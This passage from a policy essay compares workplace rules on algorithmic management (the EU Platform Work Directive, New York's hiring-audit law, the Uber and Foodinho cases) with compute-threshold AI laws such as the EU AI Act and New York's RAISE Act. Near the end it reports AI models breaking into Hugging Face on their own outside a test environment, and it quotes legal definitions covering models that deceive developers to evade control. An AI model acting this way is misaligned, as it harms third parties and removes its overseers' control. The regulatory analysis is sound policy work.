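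The *human oversight* rules require the platform to have enough trained staff with the authority to override the software, and to protect them from dismissal for doing so. The platform must also evaluate at least every two years how the systems' decisions affect people, including whether they discriminate. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The worker is entitled to written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. She can ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

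Human Rights Watch has some evidence that such reviews would find mistakes. In its survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those had later been cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own reports from a place with no such law, so they suggest a problem but don't show that the European remedy solves it. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, an Oxford law professor whose team's proposals were partly adopted in the directive, wondered in a letter to colleagues whether a right to a human decision should exist at all (Adams-Prassl, 2025). One reason for doubt is that a member of staff who confirms several hundred suspensions a day satisfies the law's wording but adds little judgement, and a tired manager may be less consistent than the software. The rights to reasons and review are easier to defend because they help the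 worker contest the decision with whoever made it.

The consultation rules extend the older German and French model to apps. Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing automated systems or substantially changing them, and platforms with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert. Platforms must also provide a channel through which workers can contact one another privately. Warehouse employees meet at work, but couriers who don't know one another cannot organise without a way to make contact.

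The directive divides its protections between people with employee status and everyone else:

| Rule | Self-employed courier | Courier with employee status |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of data | Yes | Yes |
| Information about automated systems | Yes | Yes |
| Human decision on closing an account | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation and review | Yes, or similar rights under a separate EU regulation for business users | Yes |
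| Health and safety duties covering the software | No | Yes |
| Consultation of representatives before changes | No | Yes |

The rights in the upper rows depart from traditional labour law because a worker can have them without an employment contract. A self-employed courier gets them because an app manages her by automated means, even if no court would call her subordinate.

### Four countries on time

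A directive generally takes effect through national legislation, and EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to pass it. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian news report citing the news site EUobserver. About ten others had finished consulting employers and unions or had published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employee status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive in place. Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. EUobserver's summary, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026), adds that unions fear some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing worker protections.

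A courier in Munich therefore gained little on 2 December. EU directives bind governments, and a worker generally can't rely on one directly in a case against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million over a whistle-blower directive. That puts pressure on the government but doesn't help the courier in the meantime. On the day of the deadline, Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president for jobs, urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

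### The Quality Jobs Act

Privacy International, a campaign group, observes that the directive now gives platform workers protections on paper that other workers lack. A warehouse picker has no equivalent EU right to know the main parameters of the program that rates her, though her employer may run much the same kind of software as a delivery app. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an EU survey from October 2026 in which 42% of small and mid-sized companies already used AI or algorithmic management.

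In December 2025, the European Parliament asked for a directive covering all workplaces. Its proposals would require human oversight of every decision that algorithmic management systems take or support, and let workers ask for an explanation and a review, according to ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of 'algorithmic management' systems*. But only the Commission can formally propose EU legislation. It would do so through the Quality Jobs Act, which Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced in 2025 and which also deals with health and safety, subcontracting, the move to a greener and more digital economy, and enforcement.

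The Commission had still not published a proposal on 30 November 2026. Aloisi and De Stefano reported that day that Mînzatu hoped it would adopt one in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. Until then, the best guide to that chapter was the Commission's consultation of employers and unions. *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes the aims as more transparent and "human-centred" automated decisions and protection from excessive monitoring. Pape adds that the Commission could also simplify paperwork and clarify how the new rules interact with existing ones.

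These aims leave open what legal form the rules will take. The law firm DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission had not confirmed whether there would be one directive or several instruments. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called the July proposals insufficiently ambitious and complained that the Commission often lists non-legislative measures among its options. The Commission might be able to publish a recommendation to employers quickly, but the picker could not enforce it in court.

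Aloisi and De Stefano would have the act ban the monitoring of union activity, guarantee independent human review, and require employers to assess risks to equality, health, autonomy and collective rights before introducing a system and throughout its use. Their list resembles the Platform Work Directive extended beyond platforms, which fits their view that the relationship is the same in a warehouse as on an app. Even if the Commission proposes all of it, the picker may wait years for these protections. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws came five years later.

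### Who counts as a worker?

Traditional labour law's protections depend on whether a court finds that a worker is an employee, and companies have good reason to contest this. A company cannot argue that its scheduling software is too simple for labour law to cover, but it can argue that the people the software schedules are not its employees. Simet and Bacciarelli report the European Commission's estimate that one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as self-employed. Both workers and companies have a lot at stake. In a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, where most platforms treat couriers as self-employed, respondents earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for the delivery company Glovo were employees, and the Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company in contributions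 and fines.

Similar work can also lead to different legal outcomes. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court held that Uber drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage, largely because Uber set the fares and penalised drivers who turned down too many trips. In 2023, the same court held that Deliveroo riders could not use their human right to bargain collectively to make the company negotiate with their union, mainly because they were free to send someone else in their place. The two cases raised different legal questions, but an adviser to a delivery company could still conclude that a clause allowing substitutes weakens riders' claim to employee status and may have little effect on the business if few riders use it.

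Denying that someone is an employee to avoid labour law is harder to police than keeping a training run just below a compute threshold, because courts judge subordination case by case from many facts, often years after the work is over. The directive's presumption of employment reduces the problem by making the company prove that the worker is not an employee. Extending the data rules to self-employed couriers reduces it further, since a company then gains less from denying that they are employees.

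Employment status still matters. Privacy International notes that recognised employees are more likely to be able to make systematic use of the rules on algorithms. An employee has stronger protection against dismissal if she complains. She also has a better chance of having a representative who knows what to ask for, while a freelancer who requests the parameters behind her ratings has to interpret the reply on her own.

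### Workplaces without representatives

Section 87 gives staff a say over monitoring software only where they have elected a works council. German law allows them to elect one in any workplace with at least five employees but doesn't require it, and fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces has a council. Large companies are much more likely to have one, so the share of workers covered is higher, though still less than half in the private sector.

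Worker representation is scarcer still in the United States, where only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union. An employer with a unionised workforce must generally bargain before it installs hidden cameras, but a typical American company chooses its own monitoring tools, subject to any limits state law adds.

Legislators can partly make up for a lack of collective representation by giving rights to individuals as well. Where a platform's workers have no representatives, the directive requires the platform to inform the workers directly. But of the collective rights, information is the least useful to a worker acting alone. A works council that learns that a rating system penalises sick leave can refuse to agree to it, while a single courier can complain or leave, and risks having her account closed if she complains. Kahn-Freund's doubts about statutes apply here, since a law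 can oblige an employer to negotiate but cannot make workers willing to organise.

### Cost, overlap and the vendor's secrets

Employers object that they already have enough rules. BusinessEurope (2026), the main European employers' federation, opened its reply to the Commission's consultation by stating that good jobs result from competitiveness, and Pape reports that it warned that excessive regulation would harm competitiveness. The existing rules do overlap. A company that buys software to allocate shifts may need a data protection assessment because the software uses personal data, and a safety assessment because tight shifts cause stress. The AI Act may also require it to inform staff and ensure human oversight, and in Germany it needs the works council's agreement. A small company without a legal department will find this hard, even if each requirement is reasonable.

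Much of the overlap is in the paperwork more than in the protection. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can satisfy data protection law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. A privacy lawyer approving shift software checks how it handles personal data and has no reason to ask whether anyone can work the shifts. Combining the assessments into one document, with a section for each kind of harm, would address much of the employers' complaint without removing any duties.

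There is less evidence on whether giving workers a say costs companies much. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers about new technology improved job quality and preserved the gains in productivity. It is hard to generalise from three firms in a country with a long tradition of works councils, and firms that agree to such an experiment are probably more open to consultation than most.

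Employers often do not understand the tools they are responsible for. A delivery platform that wrote its own dispatch program can state the main parameters and how much each one counts. A warehouse that buys a rating system has to ask the vendor, which may refuse to disclose a trade secret. If the system runs on a large language model, the vendor may not know the parameters or their weights either, because nobody wrote a list of weighted criteria for the model to follow. Aloisi and De Stefano would keep the employer responsible for bought-in software and make vendors accountable for flaws as well. The warehouse can still decide whether to act on a rating, and a court can order it to reinstate a dismissed worker, but neither can explain the rating if the vendor can't.

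## What have workplace rules on algorithms achieved in practice?

Many employers now use software like the warehouse's rating system, though estimates of how many depend on who is surveyed. The 42% that Aloisi and De Stefano cite comes from a Flash Eurobarometer, a short European Commission opinion poll, of small, medium-sized and slightly larger ("mid-cap") firms. Another 21% planned to use AI or algorithmic management, according to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026).

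The figure is easy to misread because it combines two kinds of software and the most common use was customer service. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), 36% of the firms already using the tools did so to monitor performance or productivity. That is about 15% of all the firms surveyed.

Other surveys give figures from 10% to 90%. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The survey listed 15 tools, from shift planners to programs that analyse the tone of phone calls, and a firm counted as a user if it had any one of them.

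Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, surveyed workers instead. Its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* is based on face-to-face interviews in 2024 with 36,644 randomly selected people in 35 countries. In the EU, 19% of employees said a computer program monitored their performance, 18% said one allocated their tasks and 10% said one set their hours. These answers are compatible with the managers' answers, because the OECD counts a firm that monitors one team out of ten as a user, while nine-tenths of its staff would tell Eurofound that no program monitors them. Some workers may also not know whether a program monitors them.

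Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) links algorithmic management software to *job strain*, which arises when a job's demands exceed resources such as autonomy and support. Performance monitoring was associated with the worst outcomes. Employees in strained jobs who were also monitored reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement than either factor alone would predict, though the extra effect was small. Automated scheduling seemed to ease the effects of strain slightly. Because Eurofound interviewed people only once, it cannot tell whether the software caused the strain or whether firms tend to monitor already stressful jobs, such as call-centre work. The findings still give reason to ask whether the rules meant to protect these workers have made any difference.

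### New York's published audits

New York City has one of the longest records of regulating hiring software. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists the main duties of employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion: they must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. Violations carry fines of $500 to $1,500 each.

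The core of the audit is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the most successful group. If a tool passes 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, but not for age or disability. It also sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a discrimination case.

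In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested the law from the applicant's side by having 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and only 13 a notice to candidates. Wright and colleagues did not conclude that violations were widespread, because the law lets employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

That discretion comes from the definition of a covered tool. The law applies only if a tool's output serves to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A bank whose recruiters see a software score beside each CV can decide that the score is one factor among several, conclude that the law does not apply, and publish nothing. It need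 not record this decision or tell anyone. An applicant who finds no audit on the bank's website cannot know whether the bank has no such tool, has one outside the definition, or is breaking the law.

The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues found ratios above 0.8 in nearly all of them. The tools may treat groups similarly, or employers with worse figures may have decided that they were exempt. Germany's test for monitoring devices avoids this problem because it does not depend on the employer's own description of the tool.

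The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how well New York City enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller's office that the local news site 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. It also relied on complaints, and received only two in two years. Applicants who do not know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" overall, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

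Better enforcement would produce more audits, but an audit can miss discrimination even when the employer does everything the law requires. The rules leave many choices to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the law as a case study, notes that these include how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. An employer may also leave out data from certain periods if it discloses the omission. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability and the range of groups covered among the law's weaknesses. They work for a company that sells auditing software, but the Comptroller, who has no such interest, was at least as critical of the law.

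A more serious problem is that an employer may sometimes rely on an audit that pools data from many of the vendor's customers. For example, a tool might pass 10% of white applicants and 5% of Black applicants at a bank, and 60% and 50% at a warehouse. Black applicants do worse at both. But if nine in ten of them apply to the warehouse, while white applicants split evenly, the pooled audit would show Black applicants ahead, with a pass rate of about 46% compared with 35% for white applicants.

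Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026) describes a Stanford study of 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithm screened for 156 employers. The vendor's combined audits had shown no bias, and the researchers found clear racial disparities only when they separated the data. An employer that had published the vendor's combined figures would have met the law's requirements in good faith.

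### Uber, Ola and the symbolic human

European workers can rely on an older rule, Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can normally ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the result. Article 15 entitles her to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. Both articles apply whether or not she is an employee, so they are useful to couriers and drivers.

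The word "solely" gives companies a loophole similar to the one in New York. In the Eurobarometer, 90% of firms said that people make the decisions, and firms reported that only 2% of decisions were fully automated. If judges accepted such answers without checking, Article 22 would protect hardly anyone at work.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber, whose European headquarters are in the city, to explain its decisions in a case brought by drivers from Britain and Portugal who had lost their accounts after its systems flagged them for fraud. A lower court had ruled for Uber in 2021 because staff in a risk team had reviewed the cases. The appeal court was not satisfied that this review was much more than symbolic, partly because nobody from the team had spoken to the drivers, so it treated the decisions as automated. In a parallel case, it ordered the ride-hailing company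 Ola to explain the fraud scores and earnings profiles that its software assigned to drivers. The court did not let either company use trade secrets as a reason to avoid explaining itself.

Because of these rulings, a company can no longer count on a staff member's click to exempt a decision from Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a recruiter who almost always follows a ranking.

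The case advanced the law more than it helped the drivers. The appeal court ordered an explanation about three years after some of them had lost their income. A driver can use an explanation to show that the fraud allegation was wrong, but only by starting another dispute. Uber also failed to supply everything the court had ordered for two of the drivers, and in October 2023 a Dutch court held it liable for €584,000 in penalties. Few drivers could have pursued the case this far without the union and the campaign group that supported them.

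### Two fines for the same company

Regulators can act without waiting for a worker to sue. Italy's data protection authority has acted twice against Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary. In 2021 it fined Foodinho €2.6 million over its treatment of about 19,000 riders. The company's software rated riders and used the ratings to decide who got first choice of shifts. The authority found that Foodinho had not properly explained the system to riders, ensured that the ratings were accurate and fair, or given riders a way to have a person reconsider a decision. It ordered the company to fix these problems.

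In October 2022 Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old rider, died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery. Glovo's system then sent him a message closing his account for breaking its terms. The authority opened a new investigation and in November 2024 fined Foodinho €5 million. It again found unlawful automated processing, this time affecting more than 35,000 riders. It also found that the company had used facial recognition to check riders' identities and had passed their location to other companies, even when the riders were not working. The authority banned the facial recognition and ordered Foodinho to have trained staff review automated decisions.

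Some of the practices in the second case were new, so the first fine may have had some effect. But three years after the authority ordered Foodinho to let riders contest automated decisions, it still had to order human review. A fine of €2.6 million came to less than €140 per rider, which a company may treat as a cost of doing business. Aloisi and De Stefano want the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act to include a duty to suspend harmful systems. Foodinho would then lose the benefit of a tool for as long as it delayed fixing it, like the French companies whose AI tools judges suspended for lack of consultation.

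### Suing the vendor

American applicants have no equivalent of Article 22, so they have turned to ordinary discrimination law, which predates hiring software by decades. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the federal employment regulator. Its software had automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant discovered this when she resubmitted her application with a later date of birth and got an interview. More than 200 rejected applicants shared the settlement. The case was easy because someone had written the age limits into the program.

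Derek Mobley, the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday*, is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday itself, arguing that its screening tools put applicants at a disadvantage because of race, age and disability.

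Workday replied that it was a software supplier and had hired nobody. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. American discrimination law covers agents to whom an employer delegates its traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants. She contrasted this with an employer filtering applicants in a spreadsheet, where the spreadsheet's supplier takes no part in the choice. Her reasoning depends on whether the employer has given the vendor the power to reject applicants, not on how advanced the software is.

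In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over who had been rejected through Workday's platform since September 2020, so that they could join the age claim. The group could be very large, as Workday had told the court that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in that period. In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age discrimination statute does not allow job applicants to bring this kind of claim.

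None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. But they have given Mobley a way to get evidence that the vendor would prefer to keep private, which New York's law does not give applicants. Lawsuits like this one have mattered more since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop prioritising cases of *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group and no proof of intent is required. Most claims about screening software are of this kind, because developers rarely set out to exclude anyone.

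### Colorado retreats

Colorado went further than any other American state with a 2024 law that would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, including hiring. Employers would also have had to carry out impact assessments. After businesses objected, legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026 before it took effect. The new version, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments and focuses on informing people and letting them challenge decisions.

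Other states have mostly adapted existing discrimination or privacy law:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main effect at work |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, amendment to its human rights law | In force since January 2026 | Bans uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect; requires notice to workers and applicants |
| California, civil rights regulations | In force since October 2025 | Apply discrimination law to automated tools; require employers to keep records for four years |
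| California, privacy regulations | Duties on automated decisions start in January 2027 | Require notice and access to information, with a right to opt out or appeal |
| Texas, 2025 AI law | In force since January 2026 | Bans only intentional discrimination |
| Colorado, 2026 replacement law | Starts in January 2027 | Requires notice, an explanation of adverse decisions and a chance of human review |

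The Illinois and Texas laws have similar start dates, but an applicant in Illinois can base a complaint on the tool's results, while one in Texas would have to show that somebody meant to discriminate. In 2025 California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss staff, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too broad. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, singling out Colorado's.

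The Canadian province of Ontario requires employers with at least 25 employees to disclose in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. In the magazine Policy Options, the policy analyst Farzad Shahinfard calls this a sensible first step but objects that it leaves out software that assigns work, sets targets and triggers discipline. Shahinfard proposes a public registry in which employers would record what each system does, which data it uses and how a worker can challenge it. The registry would partly solve New York's problem, since an inspector could compare it with what a company has bought, but it would still depend on employers admitting that a tool "significantly" shapes their decisions.

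### What consultation can change

Giving workers a say before a tool arrives might prevent some of these disputes. The most direct test of this idea is an OECD experiment in three German manufacturing firms, described in Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*. Workers took part in a laboratory exercise with a simulated management system, which affects what one can conclude from the results. Changes to the system's design could affect both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed which design they wanted, and agreed on one that they thought would improve the job while keeping the productivity gains.

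The experiment shows that the two sides can find such a design together, which is evidence against the claim that every concession to workers reduces the firm's output. But the gains were the participants' own judgements about a simulation, and nobody had to work under the system for a year or meet a quarterly target with it. The paper recommends further experiments with more participants, in other sectors and countries.

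In the OECD's survey of managers, almost two-thirds of firms using these tools already consulted workers or their representatives, and nearly 90% had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines or audits. Yet nearly two-thirds of managers at firms using the tools reported at least one concern about them. The most common, reported by 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable when a decision was wrong. The survey does not measure how much the consultations changed, and a single meeting could count as one.

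Workers' representatives may also struggle to use the opportunity. Tea Jarc of the ETUC told Euronews (2025) that many unions lack the expertise or capacity to negotiate over algorithms. According to Eurofound, about a fifth of EU employees have neither formal representation nor workplace meetings where they can express their views.

Evidence from real workplaces is more encouraging, though less direct. In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026) compared how job quality changes across EU countries as digital monitoring and algorithmic management spread to ordinary jobs. Some forms were associated with less autonomy and more intense work, but almost only in central and eastern Europe. In western countries the effect on job quality was generally neutral. They attribute the difference to the west's stronger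 labour market institutions.

One would expect this if a worker's position matters more than the tool, but countries also differ in other ways. The study found that software was more likely to monitor and routinise manual work than intellectual work, so a country's mix of industries might explain part of the gap. Research on industrial robots in Germany helps a little because it compares plants within one country. When plants installed robots, workers with a works council were less likely to lose their jobs. The councils did not deter firms from buying robots, and productivity grew faster afterwards. They made less difference when replacement workers were scarce, which fits Hirschman's view that exit and voice can substitute for each other. Robots do not rate or dismiss workers, however, so this is only indirect evidence about algorithmic management.

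### Better documents, few better decisions

Disclosure rules have the weakest record, and they have produced few documents. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that only 39 protected workers in their AI policies. Across all areas of AI policy, it found evidence of implementation in just 55% of the cases where a framework was active. A country can therefore score well on principles while its workers notice no change. New York's audits have the same limitation for individual firms, because a published ratio does not show whether the employer changed the tool or whether anyone got a job as a result.

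Rights that a person or a regulator can enforce have changed more. iTutorGroup paid its rejected applicants, Uber had to explain automated decisions to its drivers, and Foodinho had to stop scanning riders' faces. These outcomes affected identifiable people, but they were few and late, and each concerned one company. It is unknown whether other firms changed their behaviour to avoid the same treatment. Since the Amsterdam rulings, some have probably made their human review more careful, while others may only have documented it better.

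The case for collective rights rests on broader evidence about working conditions, but most of that evidence comes from comparisons in which the law is only one of several differences. Europe's slow progress on the Platform Work Directive may make better research possible. Only four countries met the December 2026 deadline, so the same delivery apps now manage couriers under the new rules in some countries and the old rules in others. Researchers could compare how often couriers lose their accounts, and how often they get them back, before and after each country changes its law. That would be a much better test than counting published notices.

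## How do capability rules work, and what can only they reach?

Uber's drivers could go to court because they knew which company had closed their accounts. A hospital that loses its patient records to an intruder may never learn who broke in or which AI model helped, and it had no dealings with either beforehand. Capability-based regulation is meant to protect the hospital by placing duties on the model's developer before any attack. Legislators therefore need to identify risky models early, and most have done so by measuring the computation used to train them.

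### From computation to harm

The case for counting training compute depends on three claims of unequal strength: that compute predicts how capable a model will be, that capability predicts how much harm someone could do with the model, and that developers can measure compute before release.

A developer trains a language model by having it predict text and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its mistakes. More computation makes it possible to train a larger model on more text, and researchers have found that the error rate then falls along a fairly smooth curve, called a scaling law. But scaling laws describe prediction errors in general, so a regulator cannot use them to work out whether the next model will find flaws in a hospital's software. A compute threshold therefore assumes that dangerous skills improve roughly in step with everything else.

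A model's capability affects how bad the worst case could be, but it is a poor guide to how often that case will occur. A model that is good at breaking into computers does damage only if somebody misuses it, or it acts without permission, against a target with weak defences. A hospital that updates its software promptly is safer than one that doesn't, whichever model the intruder uses.

The claim about measurement is the strongest. If a developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The developer must reserve the chips and electricity well in advance, so it knows the approximate total before training starts, and before there is a model whose abilities anyone could test. The EU's legislators relied on this advance knowledge. The AI Act's preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, says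 that developers allocate compute up front and should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

Large training runs are also hard to hide because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes, they need physical infrastructure and a great deal of power. Yet regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies' billing records could provide a partial check now, but not for developers that own their data centres or spread a training run over several suppliers.

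### Three laws in December 2026

The EU, California and New York have all built laws on this reasoning. The table compares the rules for the most capable models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
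| Who has the full duties | Every provider of a covered model | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and test summaries, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish test summaries, report incidents, register with the state |
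| Time allowed to report an incident | 2 to 15 days by severity, under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In the EU, crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", a legal category that depends on whether the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider can contest the classification with evidence about what its model can do. Under RGPD's *Article 51*, the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold, on its own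 initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The threshold therefore determines who has to prove what, much like the presumption of employment in the Platform Work Directive.

California and New York define a "frontier model" by a threshold of 10^26 training operations, so the definition covers a harmless model just above it and excludes a dangerous one just below. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, traces the threshold to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, and sees no strong technical basis for it. No model on the market had crossed it when the order was issued.

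A large developer in either state must publish a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes the crude scoring programs that have harmed people under an institution's authority.

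Neither state sets its own safety standard. Each developer chooses the capability thresholds at which it will add safeguards, so a developer that sets lax thresholds and keeps to them has complied. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observes that much of the law codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow. Making those promises binding is still useful. New York's attorney general can fine a large developer for departing from its own framework, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

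Enforcement is at an early stage. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The European Commission can now demand documents, test models and restrict their sale, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Illinois has enacted a law with the same threshold as California's. The Illinois law starts in 2027 and requires outside evaluation.

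### Harms between strangers

The best argument for these laws is that they protect people who have no relationship with anyone involved. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. Intruders can exploit such flaws against anyone who runs the affected system, including a hospital that doesn't use AI.

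Sometimes there isn't even a human attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, acting on their own outside the test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business report, describes the incident. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. A rule on employers or schools could not have prevented the break-in, because nobody was using the models to make a decision about Hugging Face.

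An engineered pathogen is an even clearer case, because the first victims might be people who shared a train carriage with someone infected. A relationship-based rule has to identify the powerful party in advance, as labour law does when it requires a warehouse to consult its staff. Here, no such party exists until the attack happens, and the attacker's power over the passengers lasts only as long as the attack. Criminal penalties deter only people who fear being caught, and damages are of limited use if the attacker has no money or thousands have died.

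The developer is the only party that legislators can identify beforehand. It can test whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious use and delay the release. Few developers work at this level, so one set of tests can protect a very large number of possible victims.

Others besides developers can also reduce these harms. Laws can require software companies to fix flaws, and firms that make DNA to order to refuse dangerous sequences. Of the two approaches, only capability rules reach strangers, but these duties can reach them too, because they depend on neither a power relationship nor a model's capability. How much capability rules add depends on whether defenders can keep up, which is doubtful when a model finds thousands of flaws and each user must install the fixes.

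The laws also reach fewer of these harms than their purpose suggests. Under the RAISE Act, an incident is reportable if it causes death or injury in certain ways, if a catastrophic risk materialises, or if a model deceives its developer to get round its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody and did modest damage would count only if it involved such deception. Under the EU's code, companies should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, so the code would be more likely to cover a case like Hugging Face's. Neither state designed its threshold of harm to catch warning signs, although a small incident can be the best evidence that a large one is possible.

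The RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue for violations, though it leaves their rights under other laws intact. A hospital would benefit if the developer's precautions prevented an attack on it, but if they failed, any fine would go to the state.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If training efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a capability that once needed *C* operations needs *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. A threshold fixed at *C* then no longer covers some models as dangerous as those it originally covered.

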